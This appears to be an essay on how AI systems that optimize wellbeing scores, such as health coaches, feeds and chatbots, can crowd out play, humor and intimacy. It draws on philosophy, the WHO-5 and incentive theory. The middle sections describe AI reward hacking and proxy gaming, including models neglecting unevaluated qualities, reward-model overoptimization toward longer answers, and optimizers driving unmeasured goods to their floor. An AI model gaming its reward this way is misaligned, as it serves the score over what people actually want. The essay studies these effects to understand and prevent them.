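# Protecting play, humor and intimacy when AI optimizes wellbeing metrics

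## Play, humor and intimacy, and how wellbeing is measured

The WHO-5, the World Health Organization's wellbeing questionnaire, has five statements, one of which is about waking up fresh and rested (WHO, 2024). None of the other four mentions friends or laughter. Someone who stays up until two in the morning laughing with old friends will probably not wake up rested, so software that set out to raise that person's score might discourage those late nights.

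Play, humor and intimacy are hard-to-measure goods. People value them, but no easily collected, reliable number tracks them. Wellbeing measures, such as life satisfaction ratings and sleep scores, are numbers meant to show how well a person's life is going. Companies increasingly tune feeds, health coaches, workplace software and chatbots to these measures or to rougher substitutes. The worry is crowding out, in which pursuing one good reduces another by using up time, attention, privacy or motivation. Little direct evidence shows whether this happens to play, humor and intimacy, so much of the argument relies on neighboring research. It therefore helps to know first what these goods are and how much of them the usual questionnaires already measure.

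### Play

Many later writers start from the description of play that the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga (1949) gave in *Homo Ludens*. He describes play as a free activity that stands consciously outside ordinary life, brings no material profit, and keeps to its own rules and its own limits of time and place, yet absorbs the player completely. Huizinga puts freedom first: "Play to order is no longer play." His best illustration is a four-year-old playing trains at the front of a row of chairs. When his father hugged him, the boy, who knew perfectly well that the carriages were chairs, objected that kissing the engine would stop them from believing it was real.

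The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that people quote this line from Suits's book and ignore the rest. In Suits's account, a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way to reach that goal, which in golf would be to carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The players accept the rules because they want the challenge the rules create. An essay on Suits in the New Statesman (2019) points out that a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride. A system that measured only whether the climber reached the summit would choose the helicopter because it is more efficient.

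Games and play are different. Reimer (2024), in *Play as an Autotelic Activity*, defends Suits's view that people play when they do something for its own sake, and he notes that one person in a match can be playing while another is working for money or fame. Similarly, you might bake a cake for a birthday party or because you like baking, and the baking looks the same in both cases. Psychologists call doing something for its own sake intrinsic motivation.

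The details remain in dispute. Stephen Schmid prefers to define play by the player's reasons, such as fun or challenge. Richard Royce doubts Suits's further claim that play always borrows resources from some useful purpose, as when a boy plays with his mashed potatoes. If Suits is even partly right about this, play will tend to look like waste to anyone who tracks only the useful purpose.

This helps explain why play is hard to measure. A wristband can log a player's steps in a football match but not the reason for running. Laughter is a poor guide too, because, as Huizinga noticed, people play football and chess in deep seriousness, with no urge to laugh. Being watched also affects play. Huizinga describes how players like to keep their game secret from outsiders, and how a spoil-sport wrecks it for everyone by stepping out of it. An app that asked the boy on the chairs to rate his fun from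 one to five would interrupt his game, much as his father did.

That comparison is a conjecture, and Huizinga worked from history and anecdote, not experiments. Still, on Reimer's account, the sign of play is how a person answers when asked why she is doing something ("I just like it"), and researchers can ask that question. Asking is slower and more expensive than counting steps, and may be practically impossible for a product with a hundred million users.

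### Humor

Philosophers have argued about humor for some 2,500 years and reached little consensus, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The leading account today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, is the incongruity theory, which holds that people laugh at things that violate their mental patterns and expectations. Lambert Deckers demonstrated this without a joke. He had people lift a series of weights that looked and weighed the same, and most of them laughed when they came to one that was much heavier or lighter.

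Incongruity alone can't explain humor, because a violated expectation may just as easily frighten or disgust. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) propose that a situation is funny when a person sees it as a breach of how things ought to be and, at the same time, as harmless or acceptable. Tickling fits this account because it is a mock attack that seldom gets a laugh from someone who doesn't trust the attacker.

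In one of their experiments, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis watched 73 people read a short story in which a man either buries or snorts his dead father's ashes, depending on the version. Of the readers who could see the man's behavior as both wrong and not wrong, 44 percent smiled or laughed, compared with 13 percent of those who could see it only one way.

Another of the experiments bears more directly on measurement. Students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer, a very large car, to promote itself to its members. The raffle amused 92 percent of the students who never went to church and 62 percent of the churchgoers, yet the two groups reported disgust at nearly the same rate, 69 and 65 percent. Only 39 students read that version, and the percentages fit a split of 13 non-churchgoers and 26 churchgoers, so two or three different answers would have changed the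 gap in amusement considerably. The experimenters also could not assign students to be churchgoers, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the direction fits the common experience that people are less amused by jokes about things they care about.

A funniness score for that story would have to average over readers who hold different things sacred. Most of the non-churchgoers felt both amusement and disgust, so a system that recorded only the disgust would have classified a successful joke as a harm.

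Scholars disagree about whether humor is a kind of play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors the idea. Huizinga resisted it and thought a clown's performance could hardly count as genuine play. Humor and play clearly overlap, but someone could lose one and keep the other. A chess club may have no jokes, and people who are hard at work tell plenty of them.

### Intimacy

In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described intimacy as a cycle of disclosure and response. One person tells another a personal fact or, better, a feeling. The listener responds, and the speaker feels close to the listener if she interprets the response as understanding, accepting and caring. In this model, her interpretation matters more than what she disclosed or what the listener actually did. Over many exchanges the two people form a general sense of how close they are, which can go beyond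 anything that happened in a single conversation.

*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested the cycle with diaries. Students filled in a short form after each social interaction, for one week in the first study and two weeks in the second. In the first study, they recorded every interaction of ten minutes or more and rated on five-point scales how much they had disclosed, how much the other person had disclosed, how accepted they felt and how much intimacy they experienced. Disclosure on both sides went with greater intimacy, and feeling that the partner was responsive explained part of the link. In the second study, disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts.

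Researchers can measure intimacy, but it takes sustained effort from participants. Of the 104 students who began the one-week study, 15 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 19 who had filled in more than a quarter of their forms from memory. That left usable data from 69, about two thirds of the group, even though the students were volunteers with course credit and a lottery as incentives. The researchers also asked the students afterwards how much the study had changed their social lives, a sensible precaution because knowing that you will rate a conversation in ten minutes may change the conversation.

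The students rated their partners' disclosures, so the ratings record only one side's view of the intimacy. Nearly every wellbeing score also covers only one person in a relationship. Your sleep data, for example, doesn't show a friend's loss.

### Do these goods matter beyond how people feel?

If play, humor and intimacy mattered only as ways of feeling good, the difficulty of defining them would not matter, because a designer could measure the feeling and ignore its source. Whether they matter only in that way depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three standard kinds of answer that philosophers give to this question.

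Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a game of cards, like anything else, is good for you insofar as you enjoy it.

Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. Economists adopted this view partly because choices can be observed and seem to reveal preferences, while pleasure can't be observed directly. The view attracts anyone with a log of clicks for the same reason. But choices can mislead. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy because the drug is free and never runs out. If wellbeing is a count of satisfied desires, the addict is doing very well. Desire theorists can answer that what matters is what people want for their lives as a whole, and most people don't want to be addicts. Another case challenges that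 answer. An orphan who grew up in a monastery chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. Someone who has known little close friendship might rank it low for the same reason.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person in their own right and not just because she enjoys or wants them. The legal philosopher John Finnis counts play as a basic good, and Martha Nussbaum includes play and laughter among the central capabilities that a decent society should put within everyone's reach. Critics call such lists elitist because they seem to imply that a thing can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. A common compromise is that these goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Play easily meets this condition, because someone who does an activity for its own sake already wants to do it.

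Suppose a coaching app leaves a woman calmer, better rested and more cheerful, but she also plays and jokes less. A hedonist can ask what she has lost if she feels better over her whole life and not just this month.

The best-known reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, without your knowing you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. By that reasoning, a perfect imitation of a friend would leave something out even if it produced every feeling a friend does.

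The encyclopedia's entry rightly warns against treating the experience machine as a quick refutation of hedonism. Hedonists can reply that keeping our intuitive attachment to real activities brings us more pleasure, because people who consciously chase pleasure can't lose themselves in reading or games and so end up with less of it. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism.

Oddly enough, this defense of hedonism is also an argument for leaving play alone. If pleasure comes most readily to people who aren't aiming at it, then an app that keeps reminding them to aim at it is taking a risk with their pleasure. (An app that worked silently in the background might escape the paradox, which concerns a person's own conscious aims.)

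A hedonist should also accept a simpler reply that doesn't involve machines. The challenge assumes that the woman feels better, but the app only has a score. Whether that score still matches her feelings after a year of effort to raise it is an empirical question, and the answer matters as much to a hedonist as to anyone else. The case where her feelings improve permanently but the play is gone remains in dispute, and no questionnaire will settle it.

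### What the questionnaires pick up

Topp, Østergaard, Søndergaard and colleagues (2015), in *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, count the WHO-5 among the most widely used wellbeing questionnaires, with translations into more than 30 languages. Respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful and in good spirits, felt calm and relaxed, felt active and vigorous, woke up fresh and rested, and had a daily life full of interesting things. Each of the five ratings runs from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and the total, out of 25, is multiplied by four to give a percentage. A result below 50% suggests poor wellbeing and is a reason to look further, for instance for depression.

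One late night with friends a fortnight would hardly affect the score. Two a week might move the answer on waking rested down a step, from "most of the time" to "more than half of the time", which lowers the score by four points out of 100. If the same evenings moved cheerfulness up a step, the score would stay the same. The WHO-5 therefore counts the cheerfulness that comes from an evening with friends, but it counts cheerfulness from any other source equally, and it gives good sleep the same weight as good spirits. Someone who gave up seeing friends and found another way to stay cheerful without losing sleep would score higher.

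Its designers reasonably left things out, because they were building a short check on mental wellbeing, and a list of everything worth having would be out of place at a doctor's office. The omissions become a problem when someone else adopts a short check like this as the goal.

The life satisfaction ladder leaves a different gap. It is a single question that has respondents rate their life from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The question doesn't list specific goods, so respondents decide for themselves what counts. Their rating can in principle reflect any good, but a change in how often a person plays would have to be large to move a single rating of her whole life.

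PERMA, psychologist Martin Seligman's framework, stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It comes closest to an objective list, and its accompanying questionnaire includes items on feeling loved and on losing track of time in something enjoyable. Harvard's flourishing measure has two items on contentment and satisfaction with relationships. The polling company Gallup's daily questions on positive experience include whether the respondent smiled or laughed a lot yesterday.

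The table gives the nearest item that each measure has to each good.

| Measure | Play | Humor | Intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction ladder | None; one overall rating | None; one overall rating | None; one overall rating |
| WHO-5 | Interest in daily life | Cheerfulness | None |
| PERMA questionnaire | Absorption, losing track of time | Joy | Feeling loved, support, satisfaction with relationships |
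| Harvard flourishing measure | None | None | Contentment and satisfaction with relationships |
| Gallup daily questions | Enjoyment, doing something interesting | Smiling or laughing | None |

The items in the table cover intimacy, humor and play only partially. Intimacy is covered best, at least in the longer questionnaires, but being satisfied with one's relationships is not the same as the exchange that Reis and Shaver described. A person can be content with friends to whom she tells nothing. Gallup's question about smiling and laughter is the only item that comes close to naming humor, and people also smile out of politeness. Play is covered worst in one respect, because no item separates what people do for its own sake from what they do for a result. Several items measure absorption or interest, but a surgeon or a tax lawyer can also be absorbed and interested at work.

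Broader frameworks for AI cover some of this, and some groups have begun to score models against them. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* describes a Harvard program that considers AI's effects along six dimensions. One is relational wellbeing, where the explicit aim is for AI to strengthen human relationships, not replace them with artificial ones. Leisure is included with meaningful work under spiritual wellbeing, but humor isn't included anywhere. These dimensions are meant for thinking about AI, so a company that wanted to tune a product to them would still need numerical measures.

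### Proxies, optimization and Goodhart's law

Leaving play, humor or intimacy out of a wellbeing questionnaire can cause harm once an AI system starts trying to raise the score. The omission does no harm when the questionnaire is used only for measurement.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers or users want. Optimizing means trying many variations, keeping the ones that raise the number, and repeating. A health app might send one group of users a bedtime reminder at ten and another group a reminder at eleven, compare their sleep scores, and adopt the better time for everyone. Optimization pressure is how hard and how long the system optimizes. A single reminder applies little pressure, but an app that runs thousands of these comparisons over years applies a lot, and each comparison favors whatever raises the score, even if it has side effects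 nobody intended.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to what it stood for once it becomes a target. Waking up rested may be a fair sign that someone's life is in decent order if nobody is coaching them. After an app has spent a year getting them to bed by ten, it may mainly reflect their bedtime. The link doesn't always weaken, though, and better sleep might well leave people with more energy for games and friends.

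There is still a serious case for using wellbeing measures to steer AI. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that people pursue what they measure. Its examples are nations that measured GDP and pursued it at great expense, and companies that measured clicks and became very good at keeping people hooked. The essay therefore proposes measuring something closer to a good life, with PERMA as an imperfect starting point. It concedes that a wellbeing measure is only an approximation and costs more to apply than a count of minutes on a site, but suggests that language models could narrow the gap, for instance by interviewing people about how a product has affected them.

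If that works, some things that are hard to measure today will become easier. This would help with play and humor, because a researcher could learn more from asking a few good questions about why someone did something, or why they laughed, than from any sensor. Intimacy is harder to measure because the richest data on a close conversation would come from listening to it, and two people may not have that conversation if they know software is listening.

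A wellbeing score is a better target than a click, and even a partial measure may do more good than harm. Whether it does depends on the system and on how strongly it optimizes the measure. The question is pressing for four kinds of system because they are close to daily life. Recommender systems choose and order what a person sees in a feed, and their operators tune them to viewing time, clicks and, increasingly, survey answers. Health trackers and AI coaches work on sleep scores and step counts, which users may start to pursue as ends in themselves (the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture). Employers use algorithmic management, software that assigns, times, monitors or rates work. Companies shape chatbots through preference training, which teaches a language model to produce answers that score well on a model of human ratings. Some of those companies sell chatbots as companions,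 for which a loneliness scale is the obvious measure.

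## How optimizing a partial measure takes resources from the rest

If an app persuades someone to take a walk instead of spending a dull hour on the sofa, her step count rises and she gives up nothing she values. If the walk replaces an hour of cards with a neighbor, she gives up something the step count doesn't measure. Economists studied such trades long before anyone optimized an app, using employees and bonuses as examples. Computer scientists have since proved related results for AI.

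### Effort moves to the task that pays

People were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores when Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wrote *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper's model shows how the opponents could be right.

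Standard models of incentive pay gave a worker one task, so a bonus could only change how much she worked. In the new model, several tasks compete for her attention, so a bonus for one also draws it away from the others.

The clearest case is a home remodeling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The model assumes that he will willingly work some hours for a flat fee, that an hour of work is equally hard for him whichever task he spends it on, and that a job with none of the unmeasured work is worth nothing to her. Under a flat fee, he doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he follows her wishes. If she adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, so he spends them all on speed and the job becomes worthless to her. Her best contract therefore has no bonus,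 even though she can measure punctuality.

The result is this extreme because the contractor starts out indifferent, so even a tiny bonus shifts all of his attention. A real contractor may take pride in careful work, in which case a small bonus would shift only some of it.

Some evidence suggests that employers behave as the model predicts. Fast-food franchisees, who own their stores, paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profits. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a store he doesn't own. Other explanations could also fit this pattern.

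In the same model, though, better measurement of the main job could leave more room for games and chat at work. An employer can keep people on the main job by rewarding it or by banning the alternatives. If she can measure and reward the main job well, she has less need for bans, which is why a salesperson on commission can expect more freedom during the day than a clerk on a fixed wage. But the employer won't necessarily ban the least valuable activities. In one of the paper's cases, she bans the more valuable of two personal activities because workers would spend too long on it, as they might on an absorbing game.

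### Four goods and one budget

Software that optimizes a score has no incentive to do unscored work well, unless its designers find a way to build one in. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation.

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources, such as time or attention, stop her from having as much as she likes of everything. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The designer gives the system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The system then gradually changes the world, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

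The paper's example is a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but include only the first two in the proxy. The same arithmetic applies to a health coach that scores steps and sleep for a user who also values play and intimacy. The labels and units here are only illustrative, since nobody has a scale that defines what six units of play would be.

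utility = steps + sleep + play + intimacy

steps² + sleep² + play² + intimacy² ≤ 100

No value may go below zero. Because the values are squared, each additional unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last. Raising sleep from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of the budget, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. The table shows one route the coach might take.

| Stage | Steps | Sleep | Play | Intimacy | Score (steps + sleep) | Utility |
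|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the coach does the user a lot of good, because she was short of steps and sleep, which took few resources to improve, and she had budget to spare. Her wellbeing peaks after she gives up one unit each of play and intimacy. After that she loses more than she gains. In the last stretch, the coach removes her remaining two units of play and intimacy to raise the score by just 0.14. Anyone at the company who looked only at the score would see steady improvement.

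The coach might cut play earlier, but it would end in the same state. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If some play remained, the coach could remove a little of it, use the freed budget for steps and raise the score, so that state would not be final. The theorem applies to any continuous proxy that rises whenever one of its own attributes rises.

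Someone can reach a floor and still end up much better off by the model's measure. A person who starts at (2, 2, 2, 2) loses her play and intimacy, but her utility rises from 8 to the same 14.1.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimization must end with utility below a chosen level, however low. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility must form a compact set.) This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good brings less and less benefit for the resources it takes. Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring utility below the chosen level. When both conditions hold, utility ends below that level whichever attributes the designers pick and whatever algorithm they use, as long as they leave something out.

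Play can't fall below zero, so utility in the example can't end below 14.1. The realistic worry is therefore losing all play, rather than unlimited harm. Intimacy may have a lower floor, since a hostile marriage is worse than no marriage.

Adding up the four goods also makes the example rather mild, because extra steps can always make up for lost play. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner example, by contrast, the job was worth nothing without the essential work. If you multiply the four goods instead, the total starts at 144, peaks at 625 and ends at zero. Which formula comes closer to a human life depends partly on the old question of whether friendship and play are good in their own right, which the theorems can't settle.

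### Where the argument fails

The coach's first improvements came from slack. A user who spends two hours a night scrolling without enjoying it can sleep more and still see her friends as often as before. A larger budget also helps. If the limit in the example rose from 100 to 200, the final state would be (10, 10, 0, 0), with a utility of 20, up from 16 at the start, even though play and intimacy are gone. Technology can make people richer and reduce their chores, but sleep and late evenings with friends will still compete for the same hours.

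Optimization may also stop early, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a system that raises its proxy as high as possible. A health coaching app can only send reminders, and its user can ignore them or delete the app. Software that sets work schedules has more control, so the theorems describe it better.

Stopping early can even be the best policy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined only by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe, but an agent under the right amount of restraint improves on the starting point. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimization pressure exist, but a designer still has to find them. In the table, the score is 10 at the peak and keeps rising afterwards, so the designer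 can't tell from the score when to stop.

The best reason for optimism is that play may raise the score indirectly. Suppose a person values only sleep (A) and play (C), with A² + C² = 100 and a total value of A + C. If play has no effect on the score, the highest score comes from 10 units of sleep and no play, for a total value of 10. Suppose instead that play is still not measured but leaves people pleasantly tired, so that each unit of play raises the score half as much as a unit of sleep. The highest score then comes from 8.9 units of sleep and 4.5 of play, for a total value of 13.4. If the score counted both fully, the total value would be 14.1. The indirect effect therefore recovers more than four fifths of the value lost by leaving play out of the score.

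The WHO-5's item on cheerfulness provides a link of this kind, but the protection weakens if the system finds another way to get the same effect. Suppose a breathing exercise competes for the same budget, improves the score exactly as much as play does, and has no value of its own. The system would spend part of the budget on the exercise, and the total value of sleep and play would fall from 13.4 to 12.2. If the exercise worked twice as well as play, the total would be 10 again.

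The half weight can also arise in AI systems whose behavior depends partly on how people evaluate them and partly on what their designers really want. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to such systems and prove that these systems put too little effort into qualities outside the evaluation. If λ is the share that comes from evaluation, a quality the evaluation covers gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation and w its true importance. A quality outside the evaluation gets only (1 − λ)w. If λ is one half and r and w are both 1, the weights are 1 and 0.5, which give the 13.4 of the sleep and play example. Training that gives the designers' real aims even half the weight would thus prevent most of the loss. The model assumes that effort on one quality never improves another, so it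 leaves out indirect links like the one between play and sleep.

Holmstrom and Milgrom did allow for such links, and their formula shows how much turns on them. The best reward for the measured task depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as more of it is done. The reward should shrink, sometimes below zero, if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and grow if each makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). Whether a coach should push hard on sleep therefore depends on whether sleep helps or hinders play for its users. Researchers could find that out, and the answer probably differs between a parent of small children and a student.

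### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in a reward are not always bad and that fewer errors are not always better, contrary to what designers usually assume. The finding applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes answers more likely when they earn more reward than the model's average. The paper examines how an error affects progress on the true reward, the one that captures what people want.

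If a chatbot's reward undervalues jokes but the model almost never jokes to begin with, the error makes almost no difference, because training barely affects answers that the model hardly ever gives. Shang and colleagues prove that the correct reward would have produced nearly the same model over the same stretch of training, so a reward that valued jokes properly wouldn't have taught it to joke either.

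Errors in the reward also tend to be harmless when they affect answers that score below the model's starting average. Such answers generally don't become more common, so their exact scores matter little. But an error does matter if it marks down the best available answer, which might be a joke.

Some scoring errors help a model improve. If the model already gives a mediocre answer often, training can reinforce that answer so much that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the answer lower than it deserves steers the model toward something better. By the same logic, a chatbot that often makes passable puns might become funnier if its raters scored puns too harshly.

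These proofs cover a simplified model that answers a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues found that measures of reward quality that account for harmfulness usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but their predictions were sometimes still weak.

A reward that looks accurate before training can still lead to a bad result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a mixture of what people truly find acceptable and a spurious part. It gives a simple example in which the reward appeared to predict acceptable answers before training, but training made those answers rarer.

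### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In the four-good example, nobody cheats and the coach measures steps and sleep perfectly. Goodhart's law also covers situations where people cheat or measurements are imperfect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. A feed that picks the ten jokes, out of a million, with the most laughing reactions will find funny jokes, but it will also favor jokes that happened to appear at a good moment, so the winners will be less funny than their counts suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

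The effect of optimizing a partial measure can be quite mild, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect depends heavily on how common very large errors are. If a few jokes collect enormous counts because a celebrity shared them, they will fill the top of the ranking, and further optimization may be useless or harmful. If huge errors are very rare, optimizing the score can keep working. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula for the case where the goal and the error both follow bell curves. If the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the error, each extra point of score still raises the goal by 0.8 points on average. The correlation between score and goal nevertheless approaches zero among the very highest scores, so a fading correlation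 is not enough to show that optimization has begun to do harm.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed its link to the goal. Within the usual range, friends who exchange more messages may well be closer. Software that pushed two friends to 300 messages a day would be relying on a pattern that nobody had checked at that level, and the messages might reflect anxiety more than closeness. The four-good example is also a case of extremal Goodhart, since score and utility rise together until utility peaks, and then the score keeps rising while utility falls.

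Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a sign of something instead of its cause. Close friends remember each other's birthdays, but an app that sends greetings automatically doesn't make people closer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with chatbots. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a reward model may learn to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

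Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. A company paid to lower its users' loneliness scores could survey them right after a cheerful chat. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras until people started breeding them.

### Competition with no designer

In all these cases, somebody chose the measure and could choose a better one. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) imagines a future in which competition does the optimizing and there is no designer who could change the measure.

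Bostrom calls the scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". Humor, love and game-playing come first in his list of things that people enjoy for their own sake and that arguably give life much of its meaning. People evolved a taste for them because it was adaptive. Bostrom asks why we should expect it to remain so, and suggests that the future may favor "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" over everything else.

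The argument relies on mind uploading, a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Uploads could duplicate themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could grow much faster than the economy, until the average income barely covered the cost of existing. An upload that spent some of its income on games would then make fewer copies of itself than one that only worked. Over time, those that played would die out or survive with an ever smaller share of the world's resources. Bostrom regards either outcome as a disaster.

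This case is harder than the health coach because population growth uses up any spare resources, and whoever eases off loses ground to those who don't. Jokes and dancing could then survive only through an indirect link to competitive success. Bostrom considers the best candidate for such a link, their possible use as advertisements. Like a peacock's tail, they are hard to fake, so they reveal the qualities of whoever can perform them. He doubts that this would save them. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. Inspectors might certify an upload's abilities more efficiently than a display could, much as lenders today would rather see bank statements than a Rolex. And the displays that survived might be ones we see little value in, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

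Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. He wants to weaken the assumption that we can trust evolution to lead somewhere good, and he sees no strong reason to think either that the default course is bad or that it isn't. The scenario requires that uploading works, copying goes unchecked, uploads pass a taste for drudgery to their copies, and no authority can change the rules for everyone. He proposes such an authority as the remedy.

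Above all, it depends on play being a net disadvantage. If minds that play learn faster or cooperate better, competition would favor them. Competition between companies today has a similar limit. A feed that drops friends' jokes to gain viewing time may take users from its rivals, but those users can leave if they miss the jokes. Uploads living at subsistence, by contrast, would have no customers willing to pay for fun.

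## How tracking and AI health coaching change activities done for fun

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a good that the proxy leaves out shrinks because the system diverts resources to something else. Tracking can also make an activity less enjoyable even when people keep doing it, and often when they do more of it. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with crayons, pedometers and page counters. An AI health coach adds conversation, goals and advice to the same kind of numbers, and the early evidence on such coaches is more favorable than those experiments would suggest.

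### Coloring with a counter

In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin gave 105 students crayons and ten minutes to color simple shapes. Their pay didn't depend on speed or quality. One randomly chosen group saw a running count of the shapes they had finished. The students who saw the count colored more shapes than those who didn't (8.68 on average against 6.91) but enjoyed it less (4.63 out of 7 against 5.13), though the difference in enjoyment fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .062). They also used fewer colors per shape, and independent raters judged their drawings less creative (2.58 out of 5 against 3.02).

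Etkin's explanation is that people who color for fun don't usually keep count, so a counter draws their attention to how much they have produced. People tend to think about output when they work, so the coloring feels more like work and they enjoy it less. Five more experiments tested parts of this explanation.

| Experiment | Participants | Activity | Amount, with and without a count | Enjoyment out of 7, with and without a count |
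|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 students | Coloring, 10 minutes | 8.68 and 6.91 shapes | 4.63 and 5.13 |
| 2 | 91 students | Walking, one day | About 2,900 and 1,100 steps | 4.82 and 5.33 |
| 3 | 100 students | Walking, one day | About 3,200 and 1,500 steps | 4.47 and 5.21 |
| 4 | 310 students | Reading, 8 minutes | 16.1 and 13.4 pages | 5.19 and 5.97 |
| 5 | 236 adults online | Reading, 8 minutes | 12.6 and 10.6 pages | 5.27 and 5.64 |
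| 6 | 66 students | Reading, 8 minutes | 16.7 and 14.4 pages | 4.68 and 5.37 |

Etkin reports steps as averages of logarithms, and the table shows them converted back to step counts. The enjoyment ratings for experiment 4 come from students who heard nothing beforehand about why people read. The page counts for experiment 5 come from people who had no second task while reading.

The enjoyment gaps range from about a quarter to three quarters of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much people differ from one another, but all six are in the same direction. The step counts are less reliable, because it would be surprising if looking at a pedometer more than doubled a day's walking. The comparison groups' pedometers, which had their lids taped shut, recorded low and widely scattered totals. Some may have spent the day in a bag, although nearly all the students said they had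 worn them.

Tracking reduced enjoyment even among people who wanted it. In experiment 2, Etkin offered 54 students a pedometer, and the 50 who accepted enjoyed walking less than the comparison group did. In experiment 3, a third group could look at their step count or ignore it. About 71 percent looked, and the group's enjoyment fell as much as that of students told to look. Students with a visible count also felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day, at 4.59 out of 7 against 5.18 for those who had to look. A company that recorded only steps would have called this a success, but it could have detected the harm with two short questions about mood.

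Experiment 4 tested whether the page count lowered enjoyment by making reading feel like work. Some students first saw a description of reading as useful and educational. The page count did not lower their enjoyment, apparently because the description had already made reading feel like work. Even without a page count, they enjoyed reading less than students who had not seen the description (5.18 against 5.97).

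Two results count against distraction as the reason a counter lowers enjoyment. In a repeat of the coloring experiment with 160 people, the comparison group clicked through random letters, and the group that clicked through numbers still enjoyed coloring less. In experiment 5, some readers had to remember an eight-digit number while they read, which made them less absorbed but didn't reduce their enjoyment.

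The effect also continued after the page count was gone. When Etkin removed it in experiment 5, people who had seen it read 3.75 pages in the next two minutes, compared with 4.20 for the others. In experiment 6, 27 percent of those who could see a count chose to go on reading, compared with 48 percent of those who couldn't. This last result is weaker than Etkin's reported p-value of .041 suggests, because the percentages correspond to 9 and 16 students out of 33 in each group, and the standard chi-squared test on those numbers gives about .08.

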